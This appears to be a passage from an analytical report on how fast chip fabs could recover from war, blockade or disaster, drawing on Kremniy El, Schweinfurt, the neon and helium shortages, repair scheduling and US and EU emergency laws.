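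The assumption could also exaggerate the loss. Manufacturers would put scarce chips into their most profitable products first, so the value of output would fall by a smaller percentage than the number of chips. Bloomberg Economics notes that stockpiles could reduce the loss too.

Bloomberg Economics has less support for its assumption about time. It considers a war of a few months plausible but calculates the cost of a year-long war, for simplicity and to match its other reports. The year is not an estimate of how long the fabs would take to recover. A year could still be roughly right for the chip shortage, since three months of fighting, three months of repairs as at Naka, and about four months to make and package the first AI chips would add up to ten months. Three months is optimistic for repairs, because Naka had power again within two weeks and plenty of help from the undamaged country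 around it.

Other estimates also include little about recovery. Rhodium Group, a research firm, gave annualised figures for the trade that a blockade would put at risk but did not quantify longer-term effects. In March 2026 Oxford Economics looked at how a shortage might begin. It warned that more than six months of war between the US and Iran could leave Taiwan short of gas for its power stations, according to Asia Business Daily's *Prolonged Iran War Could Lead to Power Shortages*. Taiwan could give chipmakers priority for electricity at first, but not indefinitely.

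A first-year estimate is also a poor way to judge the value of a crash programme. If every fab in Taiwan stayed shut for the whole year, the estimated loss would be the same whether they reopened in month 13 or never. To value a faster restart, researchers would need to model chip supply over several years and vary the repair time.

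## Chip plants and materials in wartime

All the repair times given so far come from disasters that ended. Aftershocks slowed the crews at Naka, but in a war, an attacker can watch a plant recover and hit it again when it is nearly ready. The best-documented chip plant in that position is a Russian one that makes fairly old and simple parts.

### Kremniy El

Kremniy El, in Bryansk, roughly 100 kilometres from the Ukrainian border, is one of Russia's largest microelectronics makers. It had 1,700 employees and sold 94% of its output to the Defence Ministry, according to The Moscow Times' *Major Russian Microchip Factory Halts Production After Ukrainian Drone Strikes* (2025). It has reportedly been attacked at least eight times since August 2023.

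| Date | Company or Russian officials | Ukrainian and other accounts |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 to June 2024 | – | Three drone attacks, one causing a large fire |
| 21 October 2024 | Power cut, energy facilities damaged, production halted | – |
| 24 January 2025 | Six drones damaged production facilities and a warehouse, production halted | – |
| Late April 2025 | – | Drone attack |
| 10 March 2026 | 7 people dead, 47 wounded | At least five missiles hit a main production building, production halted |
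| 7 July 2026 | – | Another hit, extent of damage unknown |

The company itself announced the two stoppages of 2024 and 2025. UNN's *One of the largest military microelectronics plants in Russia suspends operations* (2024) quotes the company's statement on the October attack, which also led it to evacuate 300 employees. RBC-Ukraine (2024) reported that management wanted to restart quickly but had trouble buying spare parts for the production tools and power equipment.

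It is unclear when production resumed, but the plant must have been running again by 24 January, because it then told the state news agency TASS that it had suspended operations (The Insider, *Major Russian chip manufacturer suspends production following Ukrainian drone attack*). The October stoppage therefore lasted at most 95 days. The next drone attack came about three months after the January one (RBC-Ukraine, *Drones strike Bryansk Kremniy EL plant again*, 2025).

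The attack of March 2026 was much heavier. Ukraine used Storm Shadow cruise missiles, and its defence ministry said they had damaged production facilities, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe (2026). Analysts who studied satellite images concluded that at least five missiles had hit one building, wrecking the roof and probably the floors inside (Militarnyi, *Ukrainian Missile Strike Destroys Main Production Facility at Kremniy El Plant*, 2026). The Ukrainian outlet Defense Express called the plant destroyed and said even a partial restoration would take years (Charter 97, *Defense Express*, 2026).

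Defense Express published that judgement the day after the attack, and later events cast doubt on it. Some weeks later, the partisan group ATESH said production was still halted but crews were working to restore it as fast as possible, according to Ukrinform's *Russian plant 'Kremniy El' still not resumed production after strike* (2026). Ukraine's General Staff then announced the July strike, the news site Holovne v Ukraini (2026) reported. Ukraine would have had little reason to attack the plant again if it thought the damage was beyond repair.

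Official Russian statistics offer only a partial check, because they cover all the electronics makers in the Bryansk region, and Kremniy El probably accounts for about half of their output by value. Bryanskstat (2026), the regional statistics office, reports that output fell by 29% from February to March 2026, and its April report shows a further fall of 13%. The combined drop of 38% is about what one would expect if Kremniy El lost most of its production and the other firms carried on as before. Output in March was 72% lower than a year earlier, but most of that decline had happened by February, when output was already about 60% below the level of March 2025. The value of the region's electronics shipments rose on the year, by 11% in March and 20% in April, possibly because firms sold from stock or charged more. The figures are therefore consistent with a long stoppage but do not prove one.

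Kremniy El is a poor guide to how a modern fab would fare. Workers say they still use Soviet-era machinery, according to Frontliner's *Armed Forces of Ukraine strike Kremniy EL plant in Bryansk* (2026). Old machines are easier to repair with improvised parts, and a plant making simple components can probably tolerate more dust and vibration than one making processors. But Western export controls keep Russia from simply ordering new tools from the usual manufacturers. The first difference makes recovery easier than at a modern fab and the second makes it harder, and nobody outside the plant can say which matters more.

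### Repair under repeated attack

Suppose an attacker hits a plant at regular intervals, and each strike stops production and ruins all the unfinished work. Then

*share of normal output = (days between strikes − repair time − production time) ÷ days between strikes*

or zero if the top line is negative. The table compares a chip fab with a factory making simple metal parts, using invented numbers. Both take 30 days to repair, but chips take 84 days to make and metal parts take seven.

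| Days between strikes | Metal parts | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 59% | 0% |
| 180 | 79% | 37% |
| 360 | 90% | 68% |

With a strike every 90 days, the fab would be open two-thirds of the time but would never finish a wafer. Strikes hit Kremniy El in October, January and April, about 90 days apart.

Real strikes are less thorough than this, and they can miss. The drones that cut Kremniy El's power in October 2024 presumably left many of its wafers usable, and by January the plant had finished goods in a warehouse. But assuming that repairs always take 30 days favors the defender, since every attack uses up spare parts, and some kill or drive away the people who know how to use them.

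Repair crews are also exposed to attack. Frontliner reports that the March missiles arrived during a shift change. The regional governor said one plant employee was among the dead, while local residents gave unverified figures from 17 to 200. ATESH said its agents were recording every attempt to restore production and passing the information to Ukrainian forces. Renesas could gather thousands of helpers at Naka and publish its restart dates, but the owner of a plant under attack would probably have to use smaller crews, hide its progress and send people to shelters during alarms, all of which would slow repairs. Fighting could also keep crews out altogether, as radiation did at Hitachi Chemical's plant.

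### Schweinfurt and the German bearing industry

A fuller record of repair under attack comes from the Second World War. Ball bearings let shafts turn with little friction, and aircraft, tanks and guns all needed them. In 1943, plants around Schweinfurt made about half of Germany's supply, so American planners expected that destroying them would cripple arms production.

The United States Strategic Bombing Survey examined the bearing industry's records and questioned German officials at the end of the war. It found that the first raid, on 17 August 1943, cut Schweinfurt's September production to 35% of its earlier level. Because Schweinfurt made about half of Germany's bearings, this would have cut the country's supply by about a third. A second raid on 14 October also did severe damage. Yet bearing production was back to its pre-raid level by the autumn of 1944, despite further attacks,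 and the Survey found no measurable effect on essential war production.

The Germans had time to make repairs because the Americans lost 62 of their 228 bombers in the October raid and did not attack Schweinfurt again for four months. Drones and cruise missiles carry no crews, so an attacker using them today would not have to stop for lack of pilots, though it might run short of missiles.

The bombs also did far less damage to the machines than to the buildings. A grinding machine under a collapsed roof can often run again after cleaning and minor repairs. The government put one official in charge of the recovery and gave him priority for workers and materials. He moved part of the production to other places.

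Stocks covered much of the gap in the meantime. A simple rule for any partial shortage is

*time a stock lasts = stock ÷ share of supply lost*

A factory with a three-month stock of bearings (an invented figure) could run normally for nine months after losing a third of its supply. Engineers stretched the supply further by redesigning equipment to use other types of bearing and removing unnecessary ones.

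Albert Speer, the German armaments minister, agreed in his memoirs that no weapon went unbuilt for lack of bearings. But he thought the Allies had given up too early, and that sustained attacks would have stopped arms production within months. He had reasons to dramatise his success in averting this, but his argument is plausible. The Survey's finding cannot refute it, because it covers only the actual raids, which were interrupted by the four-month pause, and not a sustained campaign.

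Chip production is much harder to disperse than bearing production. A bearing goes through a modest number of steps on machines that need little more than a solid floor, power and a roof, so a manager could put some grinders in one village and some in another. Splitting a fab this way would mean moving every wafer between sites dozens of times without contaminating it. The alternative is to build several small but complete fabs, each with its own cleanroom, water plant and at least one tool of every type, which would take years.

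A collapsed roof also does more damage in a fab. The bearing makers could salvage their machines because dust and a few weeks of rain did not ruin them. In a fab, soot can stop tools that are otherwise undamaged, as it did at Naka in 2021. Redesign is also slower with chips, because it involves software and testing. Assembly and final test are easier to spread across sites than wafer processing, although this is less true of the advanced packaging that AI chips need.

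### Ukrainian neon

War can also stop fabs far from the fighting by cutting off a material they use. Many lithography tools use lasers filled with a gas mixture that is about 96% neon. Neon makes up only 0.0018% of the air, and it is cheapest to collect as a by-product of the very large plants that supply steelworks with oxygen. The Soviet Union had built many of these plants, and Ukrainian companies purified the neon.

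When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, two Ukrainian companies, Ingas and Cryoin, supplied 45 to 54% of the neon used in chipmaking, according to a Reuters calculation (Alper 2022, *Exclusive-Russia's attack on Ukraine halts half of world's neon output for chips*). Estimates of Ukraine's share of all neon run from about 40% (Che) to as much as 70% (SPIE, *Noble gases and the shock of war*). Cryoin, in Odesa, stopped operating on the first day of the invasion to protect its staff. Ingas was in Mariupol, which Russian troops besieged and later captured.

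No major chipmaker is known to have closed a fab for lack of neon, although an industry executive quoted by Alper expected new producers to need nine months to two years. A fab must also qualify a new source of laser gas, which takes 3 to 18 months according to *Ukraine, Neon, and Semiconductors*, a briefing by staff of the US International Trade Commission (DeCarlo and Goodman, 2022). South Korea's import price for neon rose 24-fold between January and June 2022, to $2.9 million a tonne (Abachy), but by 2023 it had fallen below its January 2022 level.

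Stocks covered the first few months. The head of the market researcher Techcet told Alper that the largest chipmakers had at least two months' supply. Smaller fabs had less. For a company that had lost half its deliveries, two months of stock would last about four months, until the end of June.

Laser makers then cut their machines' neon consumption by 25 to 70% by changing software and procedures, according to SPIE. A 70% cut would more than make up for losing half the supply. These savings seem to have been possible earlier, but neon had been too cheap for anyone to pursue them.

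New neon supply arrived sooner than the forecasts implied because some of it was already in development before the invasion. Neon prices had also jumped after Russia seized Crimea in 2014, and some chipmakers had then looked for other sources. DeCarlo and Goodman estimate that Ukraine's share of chipmakers' neon was about 70% in 2014, some 20 points higher than in 2022. In South Korea, the steelmaker POSCO completed a neon plant in January 2022, a month before the invasion (Heo, *POSCO Achieves Localization of Production Facilities and Technology for Semiconductor Rare Gas*). The chipmaker SK Hynix began using Korean neon in April, and by autumn it met 40% of its needs that way (Daum, *SK hynix won't be importing neon gas from 2024*). A company could hardly have switched this quickly if it had started looking for a supplier on the day of the invasion.

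Neon recycling came too late to help much in 2022. Chipmakers normally released used neon into the air. SK Hynix announced a recovery system in April 2024, which KED Global reported recovers 72.7% of the gas. Samsung planned to use recycled neon from 2025. If all the recovered gas is good enough to reuse, a fab with SK Hynix's system needs to buy only about 27% as much neon, so the same stock would last almost four times as long.

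The chip industry was also lucky that demand for chips weakened from the second half of 2022, which reduced the need for neon just as stocks would have been running low.

### Helium from Qatar

In 2026 the war with Iran cut off another gas, helium. Qatar produced about a third of the world's supply as a by-product of natural gas. Fabs use helium to cool wafers inside tools and to find leaks, and many of these uses have no good substitute.

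Iranian attacks stopped production at Ras Laffan, Qatar's main gas complex, at the start of the war. Tom's Hardware's *The global helium shortage is a direct threat* dates the first strike to 28 February, while The National (2026) dates it to 2 March. A second attack in mid-March (Chan, 2026, *Iran war cut off helium from Qatar*) damaged helium production lines that could take years to rebuild, according to a New York Times report cited in *A Helium Shortage Is About to Hit the Chip Industry* (Small, 2026). The shutdown took 5.2 million cubic metres of helium a month off the market (Aris, 2026, *Helium shortage threatens semiconductor industry*). A consultant told The National that other sources could replace only about half of that.

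Taiwan was badly exposed because its chipmakers got nearly 88% of their rare gas imports, which include helium, from Qatar in 2025, up from 46% in 2021 (Hsiao, 2026, *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*). The neon shortage had evidently not persuaded them to diversify their helium suppliers.

Helium is also hard to stockpile because the liquid slowly boils away. *Helium Supply Shock and Semiconductor Volatility* (Kara, 2026) reports that containers stuck near the Strait of Hormuz had to vent some of theirs. It puts the reserves of East Asian fabs at 60 to 90 days and says they were almost gone by late May. For Taiwan, this is consistent with a simple calculation. If 88% of supply disappeared on 28 February and nothing replaced it, those reserves would have run out between early May and about 10 June.

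By July, however, the United States had become the leading source of helium for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, according to customs data analysed in *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan* (Wang, 2026). The market remained tight. China temporarily banned helium exports that month, and about 30% of world supply was still missing in November, according to Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026). But TSMC's share of contract chipmaking reached a record in the second quarter, which would be very surprising if a helium shortage had closed its fabs.

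Price probably explains much of this. Helium is a tiny part of the cost of an advanced chip, so a chipmaker can pay several times the usual price and outbid most other buyers. The same was true of neon, but chipmakers were the main buyers of laser-grade neon, so they had fewer other buyers to outbid.

### Losing a material and losing a plant

The neon and helium shortages suggest that chipmakers can get through the loss of a third to a half of the world's supply of a gas, making most of the adjustment in a few months. In both cases the fabs were intact, ships could reach them, and other countries already produced the same gas. A blockade that stopped all deliveries would be harder to withstand. Two months of stock lasts four months when half the supply is lost but only two when all of it is, and gas from new producers abroad could not get in.

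There is far less wartime evidence on losing a plant. Kremniy El apparently restarted within about three months of losing its power supply, but probably did not restart within a few weeks of a missile attack on its main building. Schweinfurt recovered fully in about a year, but its industry's machines could work almost anywhere. No attacker has yet destroyed a large modern fab, so there is no record of how its owner would rebuild it or how long that would take under fire.

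Ingas also lost its plant, but the loss had little lasting effect outside Ukraine. Its customers could use Korean or Chinese neon instead, because lasers run equally well on any neon of the same purity. There is no such substitute for a chip designed for one company's process.

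## Applying the record to a Taiwan disruption

How well past recoveries predict one in Taiwan depends mainly on the condition of the fabs when the crisis eases. They might be intact but cut off from power, fuel or shipping. An earthquake or a short war might have damaged them but left them accessible to repair crews. Or they might be destroyed, disabled or held by someone who keeps their owner out. One war could produce all three conditions at different sites. Mickle reports in *The looming Taiwan chip disaster that Silicon Valley has long ignored* that US officials, in secret briefings, warned executives from Apple, Qualcomm and other companies that a blockade could choke the supply of chips from the island.

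### Intact fabs without power or shipping

The closest precedents for a restart are the power cuts at Hsinchu in 1999 and Austin in 2021. A blockade would probably give more warning than the Texas storm did, so TSMC could stop starting new wafers, finish those nearest completion and shut the tools down in sequence. That should save many of the wafers that a sudden power cut would ruin.

Fuel would run short quickly, because gas-fired stations generate over 40% of Taiwan's electricity and the legal minimum stock of liquefied natural gas has in recent years been only about 11 days' use. The government could give the fabs priority for power, as it did after the 1999 earthquake, but they would still need imports. Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, told Fortune (2023) that all fabs in Taiwan regularly need imported spare parts, gases and chemicals, and that it would be extraordinarily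 difficult to keep them running without these.

An airlift could carry chips out of Taiwan and spare parts in, but it could not supply the power stations with fuel. A 300 mm wafer weighs about 128 grams, so the 165,000 wafers a month that TSMC is targeting at 3 nanometres weigh about 21 tonnes, which one large cargo plane could easily carry. By contrast, the US alone sent Taiwan 118 billion cubic feet of natural gas in 2024, according to California Insider. That is about 2.5 million tonnes in liquid form.

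A Republican bill in the US House would promote energy exports to Taiwan and offer government insurance to ships carrying critical goods there. The insurance would help if fear of attack kept shipowners away, but it would do much less if a navy turned ships back.

The power cuts lasted from minutes to days, so they are a poor guide to the effects of a long closure. No fab in this record had to restart after months without electricity. Over months, chemicals expire, seals and pumps deteriorate, and some staff find other work. Faruqui's estimate that a 3-nanometre fab would take four to six weeks to return to full volume after a seven-day strike is therefore best treated as a minimum for a long closure.

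Epoch AI's figures imply that the first AI chips would take 16 weeks to make and package after the fabs restart. If a blockade lasts 13 weeks and the restart takes six, new chips would ship in week 35. An emergency programme inside the fabs could shorten only the restart, and halving that would save three weeks, or about 9% of the total. Chips from surviving wafers could ship sooner, but for new chips, ending the blockade a month earlier would save more time than halving the restart.

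### Damaged fabs that crews can reach

The recovery at Naka after the 2011 earthquake is the obvious precedent for fabs that are damaged but accessible. The 2021 fire at Naka and the fire at Wuxi are better precedents for fabs with soot contamination and burned tools. The table compares the conditions that helped Naka recover in 2011 with those Taiwan might have. The last two columns are judgements.

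| Condition | Naka, 2011 | Taiwan after a severe earthquake | Taiwan after a short war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe access | Outsiders in after 17 days, despite aftershocks | Probably within weeks | Doubtful while new strikes are possible |
| Surviving staff | Available | Mostly available | Some dead, in the army or abroad |
| Working toolmakers | Yes, though technicians had gone home | Yes | Yes, if their staff will travel |
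| Spare parts | Borrowed from other plants and customers | Enough for a few fabs | Enough for a few fabs, with shipping uncertain |
| Intact process data | Yes | Very likely | Likely if copies exist abroad |
| Healthy sister fabs | For about half the products | Few for the newest chips | Few for the newest chips |
| Willing customers | Yes, with thousands of factory workers | Yes, but few have such workers | Yes, but few have such workers |
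| Single damaged site | Nearly (other Renesas fabs restarted early) | Not if it hit a whole science park | No |

An earthquake that wrecked one fab and left the rest undamaged would meet nearly all of these conditions. TSMC could then probably restore the building and utilities at least as well as Renesas did, since it has far more money and a large workforce nearby. How well it could restore the tools is harder to judge because no leading-edge fab has had to recover from that sort of damage.

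Process data is probably the smallest problem, because recipes are files and a company can keep copies on another continent. But engineers know a great deal that nobody has written down. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that TSMC's fabs in Phoenix still depend on around 2,000 Taiwanese engineers and staff. In a crisis those people would be an asset, because they would be safe and already know the processes. But if TSMC called them home to repair the damaged fabs, it would slow its main source of advanced chips outside Taiwan.

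Customers would be as eager to help as Toyota was, but Toyota could send electricians and maintenance crews because it runs factories. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) describes how Nvidia controls the architecture and software of its accelerators while other companies make the chips, memory and finished servers. Nvidia could pay for almost any repair but has few pipefitters to lend. The workers would have to come from builders, server assemblers such as Hon Hai and Wistron, and other chipmakers.

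It is unclear how much other chipmakers would help TSMC. The rivals that worked side by side at Naka, such as Toyota and Nissan, competed with each other but not with Renesas. Samsung competes with TSMC for contract work and would gain customers from a long closure. But Samsung and SK Hynix sell high-bandwidth memory for accelerators that TSMC makes and packages, so both would also lose sales.

### Ten damaged sites

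If ten sites each took in 2,500 helpers a day, they would need 25,000 in all. If each site also required the 80,000 person-days that Renesas estimated for Naka, the total would be 800,000 person-days. A daily workforce of 25,000 is a lot of people to house and feed, but Taiwan has hundreds of thousands of construction workers, and soldiers could help with cleaning and carrying.

The number of specialists can't be increased tenfold in the same way. They include the toolmakers' field engineers, especially those who can align the most advanced lithography scanners, and the process engineers who know how a particular fab reached its yield. Toolmakers could train more field engineers, but the training would almost certainly take longer than the repair. They could also pull engineers from customers in South Korea, Japan and the US, but that would reduce output there.

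Suppose, using invented numbers, that each site needs 2,400 specialist-weeks of work and can use at most 300 specialists at once, so a fully staffed repair takes eight weeks. Fully staffing ten sites at once would require 3,000 specialists, but only 1,000 are available.

| Plan | Sites working after 8 weeks | After 16 weeks | After 24 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 specialists at every site | 0 | 0 | 10 |
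| 300 at each of three sites in turn, 100 at the tenth throughout | 3 | 6 | 10 |

The last repairs finish in week 24, three times as long as for a single site, whether the specialists are spread across all the fabs or concentrated on one group at a time. But concentrating them restores six fabs earlier and delays none. The difficulty is political, because customers of the last fabs would have to accept waiting. If the aim is AI chips, the first group should include both a logic fab and a packaging plant, because neither is much use for accelerators without the other.

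Real specialists are less interchangeable than this. An engineer who aligns scanners for ASML can't rebuild another company's etching tool, so the specialty with the fewest people relative to its workload would determine how fast repairs went. Spare parts would be a problem too. Renesas could borrow from other plants because those plants were working and other customers agreed to wait, but ten damaged fabs would be competing for the same stock.

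### Fabs destroyed, disabled or out of reach

The precedents for a lost fab are AKM's factory at Nobeoka, which apparently never reopened, and Hitachi Chemical's plant near Fukushima, which nobody could safely enter. In both cases, customers had to rely on other factories and redesigned products. But AKM's customers could choose among several rivals' converters, while buyers of the newest AI chips would have few alternatives and far more reason to pay for a replacement fab.

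In 2022 Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, told CNN that an invader could not run the company's fabs and that "nobody can control TSMC by force". He said a fab depends on a real-time connection with Europe, Japan and the US for materials, chemicals, spare parts, engineering software and diagnosis, according to eeNews Europe's *Chinese invasion of Taiwan would make TSMC ‘not operable’, says chairman*. Liu had an obvious interest in discouraging an invasion, but Miller describes much the same dependence on imports.

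ASML and TSMC may also be able to disable the most advanced chipmaking machines if China invades. Bloomberg reported this in 2024, citing unnamed people (South China Morning Post, *TSMC and ASML can remotely disable chip-making equipment*). According to the same report in the Bangkok Post, ASML had reassured the Dutch government that it could do this remotely, and the Netherlands had simulated an invasion. Evertiq's *ASML* says disabling the machines may be unnecessary, because they need many technicians, who would be unlikely to stay.

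Whether the disabling is reversible matters a great deal for recovery, but public reports do not make this clear. If ASML only locks the software, a fab returned to its owner could restart much as it would after a long blockade. If the procedure damages optics or other parts, ASML would have to repair or replace the machines. While an occupier held the fabs, the difference would hardly matter to buyers elsewhere, because they would get no chips either way.

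In a 2021 paper in *Parameters*, the journal of the US Army War College, some American military academics went further and proposed making Taiwan "unwantable" by threatening to destroy TSMC's facilities if China invaded. The paper said Samsung would then be the only alternative for the most advanced designs, according to an article reproduced by Harvard's Ash Center. The proposal came from outside writers and was not US policy. It is also somewhat out of date, because TSMC has since started making advanced chips in Arizona.

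Estimates of the time needed to rebuild elsewhere vary. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) says a fab typically takes three to five years to build. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, cites VerWey's research on 635 fab projects between 1990 and 2020, which took 1.6 to 2.2 years from construction to production, depending on the region. VerWey's sample includes many older and simpler fabs, and the longer estimate may include planning and permits.

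Replacing Taiwan's chip production would take much longer than building one fab. IntelliNews' *Limited shift of TSMC's advanced chips to US expected* (2026) reports a January 2026 prediction by Lien Hsien-ming, president of Taiwan's Chung-Hua Institution for Economic Research, that less than 15% of TSMC's most advanced processes would be in the US by 2029. Lien was forecasting peacetime investment rather than an emergency effort, but if he is right, even in 2029 the American fabs would have to grow more than sixfold to match the company's total for those processes.

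### What a crash programme can speed up

Emergency effort can speed up work that depends on labour. At Naka in 2021, crews strengthened the cleanroom's beams in three days instead of two weeks, and toolmakers at Wuxi installed machines in three weeks instead of four to six. Governments can also speed up transport and permits. They can ask other chipmakers to give up their places in the queue for tools, and they can set up a shared stock of spare parts with a catalogue, to avoid a slow search through part numbers like Toshiba's.

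Some other steps would barely respond:

- Cycle time. A fab can rush a few urgent lots through, but giving all lots priority gives none of them an advantage.
- Complex tools. *Dispersing the Fabs*, an online analysis of TSMC's expansion, says ASML ships about 50 extreme ultraviolet scanners a year, which is close to the 44 it sold in 2024. If Taiwan lost 150 (an invented number), replacing them would take three years even if no other chipmaker received any. Raising production by half would cut that to two.
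- Process learning. A new fab at first makes many faulty chips, and engineers find the causes only by processing wafers and testing them. Running more wafers helps, but each experiment can take weeks.
- Qualification. Some reliability tests need weeks of running chips hot. Buyers of AI chips could accept more risk here than carmakers, since a data centre can replace a failed accelerator, but they would still have to know that the chips computed correctly.

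WaferTech, TSMC's early American venture, shows how long the learning can take. According to SemiAnalysis, the project needed four years to normalise operations, and its profit margin on identical products remained 20 to 25% below that of the Taiwanese fabs. Higher costs wouldn't matter much in an emergency, but low yield would limit how many chips a new fab could supply. If 30% of its chips worked, compared with 80% at the old fab (hypothetical figures), it would need almost three times as many wafers to produce the same number of working chips.

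*GATE* assumes that the cost of expanding ordinary capital quickly (the adjustment cost) rises with the square of the pace. For computing hardware it uses an exponent of 4, with a plausible range of 3 to 5. Doubling the pace would then multiply the adjustment cost by 4 for ordinary capital and by 16 for computing hardware. The exponent is the modellers' judgement, not a measurement, but it reasonably represents what buyers found during the 2021 chip shortage, when high prices brought extra supply only slowly.

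The formula from the start of this account shows how much time a crash programme could save at best:

*time to first shipment = non-overlapping steps + cycle time*

The table uses 16 weeks for making and packaging the first AI chips. It uses six weeks for restarting an intact fab, the top of Faruqui's range; 26 weeks for repairs, close to the earliest forecast for Naka; and 100 weeks for a new fab, near the middle of VerWey's range.

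| Route | Weeks before first new wafer | Weeks to first shipment | First shipment if the crash programme halves the wait for wafers | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restart an intact fab | 6 | 22 | 19 | 14% |
| Repair a damaged fab | 26 | 42 | 29 | 31% |
| Build a new fab | 100 | 116 | 66 | 43% |

Even an instant repair would leave customers waiting 16 weeks. Halving the schedule could save the most time in new construction, but it is least realistic there because so much of the schedule depends on tools that haven't been built yet. The first shipment from a new fab would also be small. To supply chips in large numbers, the owner would need a full set of tools, a good yield and enough trained people on every shift.

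### Packaging and memory

An accelerator needs logic, memory and packaging together, so

*accelerators shipped = the smallest number that logic, memory or packaging supply allows*

*Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of chokepoints in the industry, puts TSMC's share of advanced packaging at roughly 90%. If Taiwan lost all its packaging plants, about a tenth of the world's advanced packaging capacity would survive, or less if other companies also have plants there.

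Logic might be less scarce than packaging. If Taiwan makes 81 to 90% of advanced chips, 10 to 19% of capacity lies elsewhere, and the four largest designers of AI chips needed only about 12% in 2025. If phone and computer makers gave up all their chips, the surviving fabs could in theory supply most or all of the logic for that year's accelerators, but there would be packaging for only about a tenth of them. Both figures are upper limits, because many of the designs could not be made with the surviving fabs' processes and AI's share of advanced logic has grown since 2025.

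Packaging may therefore be the best place to start a crash programme outside Taiwan. It uses coarser patterns than the logic chip and does not need extreme ultraviolet scanners, so the tools should be easier to get. Amkor plans to start packaging in Arizona in 2028 and TSMC in 2029. Bringing those dates forward before any crisis would be particularly valuable, because otherwise there would be nowhere suitable to package the finished logic wafers from TSMC's Arizona fabs.

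Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory. The two largest are South Korean, so much of the supply would survive the loss of Taiwan if ships could still reach Korea during a war nearby. But SK Hynix agreed in 2024 to have TSMC make the logic layer at the base of its next generation of memory stacks, and Micron makes a large share of its DRAM in Taiwan.

A long packaging shortage would also affect memory makers. With nobody buying high-bandwidth memory for accelerators, they would probably switch their lines to ordinary memory, and switching back would take at least another cycle time. Unless someone kept ordering high-bandwidth memory during the crisis, it could run short just as packaging recovered.

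Server assembly is also concentrated in Taiwan, but it should be much easier to move because it doesn't need this kind of cleanroom and the large assemblers already have factories in other countries.

### Would mobilisation beat the forecasts?

Olcott and Oliver wrote about disasters in general, but their account of the help at Naka provides the best argument that chip production in Taiwan could recover faster than forecast. They argue that ordinary forecasts are based on ordinary resources. Renesas kept bringing its restart forward as more people and parts became available, and far more would be at stake in Taiwan. Bloomberg Economics puts the first-year cost of a war at $10.6 trillion, whereas Renesas's net loss from the 2011 earthquake was about $600 million. Governments facing a loss of trillions could spend far more than any fab owner.

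Rebuilding could also draw on existing capacity and experience. TSMC already runs advanced processes in Arizona, and in VerWey's data ordinary builders have often finished a fab in about two years. Governments could press other chipmakers to hand over their scanners, much as SK Hynix moved tools from Korea to Wuxi. That would get around ASML's limited output, but those chipmakers would lose production.

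*Dispersing the Fabs* argues the opposite most directly. A parallel leading-edge industry needs scanners that chipmakers must order years ahead, and ASML's capacity limits how fast it can make them. The Philadelphia Inquirer's column adds that the US lacks engineers to maintain the machines and oversee the processes, and that training them will take years. Lien's forecast supports both points. TSMC's American expansion has had plenty of money and political backing, but it still looks likely to provide only a small share by 2029.

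The optimists have better evidence about repairs. Extra help probably saved one to three months at Naka, and a similar effort could plausibly save as much at one or two damaged Taiwanese fabs. The sceptics have the stronger case on replacing most of Taiwan's capacity abroad, because that requires tools and experience that a larger workforce can't supply. If a single fab is forecast to take five years, a crash programme might still finish it a year or more early.

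### Legal powers and government plans

The main American power comes from the Defense Production Act of 1950. Title I lets the president require companies to accept federal contracts and put them ahead of other work, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). To control the distribution of a material in the civilian market, the president must find that it is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that defence needs can't otherwise be met without appreciable hardship. Title III allows loans, purchases and subsidies to expand or restore production.

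In a Taiwan crisis, Washington could use Title I to require American toolmakers to fill a fab's orders first. Title I would not bind ASML in the Netherlands or Tokyo Electron in Japan in the same way, so Washington would need their governments' cooperation. A priority order also does not create capacity, so if every damaged fab has top priority, someone still has to decide which one gets the next machine.

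Title VII may be closer to what worked at Naka. It authorises voluntary agreements with private industry and a reserve of executives who can join the government in an emergency. Under such an agreement, competing companies could plan repairs together, as the Upper Group did, and have some protection from antitrust claims.

The Defense Production Act has been running on short extensions. Most of its powers lapsed on 30 September 2025, according to Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse*, and Congress later restored them. A stopgap spending law signed in September 2026 extended them again, according to ASA's *Congress Advances Stopgap Funding Bill Through December 11*, and they now expire on 11 December 2026, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026). The same law bars the use of defence funds to start producing items that earlier budgets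 did not cover, according to Smith (2026), in *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11*. A new emergency programme might therefore need its own legislation.

A House bill would extend the Act to 2031. It would also limit Title I to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies, a restriction that would be little obstacle in a war over Taiwan. A House committee approved the bill 41–0 in April, but by mid-August the Senate had no companion bill.

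Most other American measures are long-term investments. The US government had funded 49 chip projects at 24 companies by August 2026, according to GAO's *Commerce Needs Plan to Meet CHIPS for America R&D Requirements* (2026). In a January trade agreement, Taiwanese companies committed $250 billion to American chip and AI industries, and Taiwan's government agreed to provide another $250 billion in credit, according to the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI*. These investments could make a future crisis less severe, but they are not plans for repairing fabs or allocating specialists during one.

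The European Union has more explicit crisis rules. Its 2023 Chips Act already provides for declaring a semiconductor crisis, and in June 2026 the Commission proposed a replacement, the Chips Act 2.0. According to Freshfields' *When Chips Run Short* (2026), a crisis requires serious disruption that causes significant shortages and seriously harms critical sectors such as energy, health or defence. The law firm thinks the loss of the leading chipmaker could arguably meet this test. Member states would then vote in the Council to activate the crisis stage for up to 12 months at a time.

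The Commission could then demand information, buy chips jointly for member states, and order certain companies to serve critical sectors first. These priority orders could go to companies with a special status under the law or to those that had accepted the duty in return for public money. The Commission could penalize a company that refused by up to 1.5% of its daily turnover for each working day, but it could not order a company to make anything it was technically unable to produce.

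That exception matters for AI chips, because Europe depends almost entirely on the US and Asia for chips below 5 nanometres, according to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). Europe could probably help a recovery most by supplying ASML's scanners and engineers. But Freshfields lists only chips, intermediate products and materials as subject to priority orders, so it is doubtful that the Commission could use such an order to move a damaged fab up ASML's queue.

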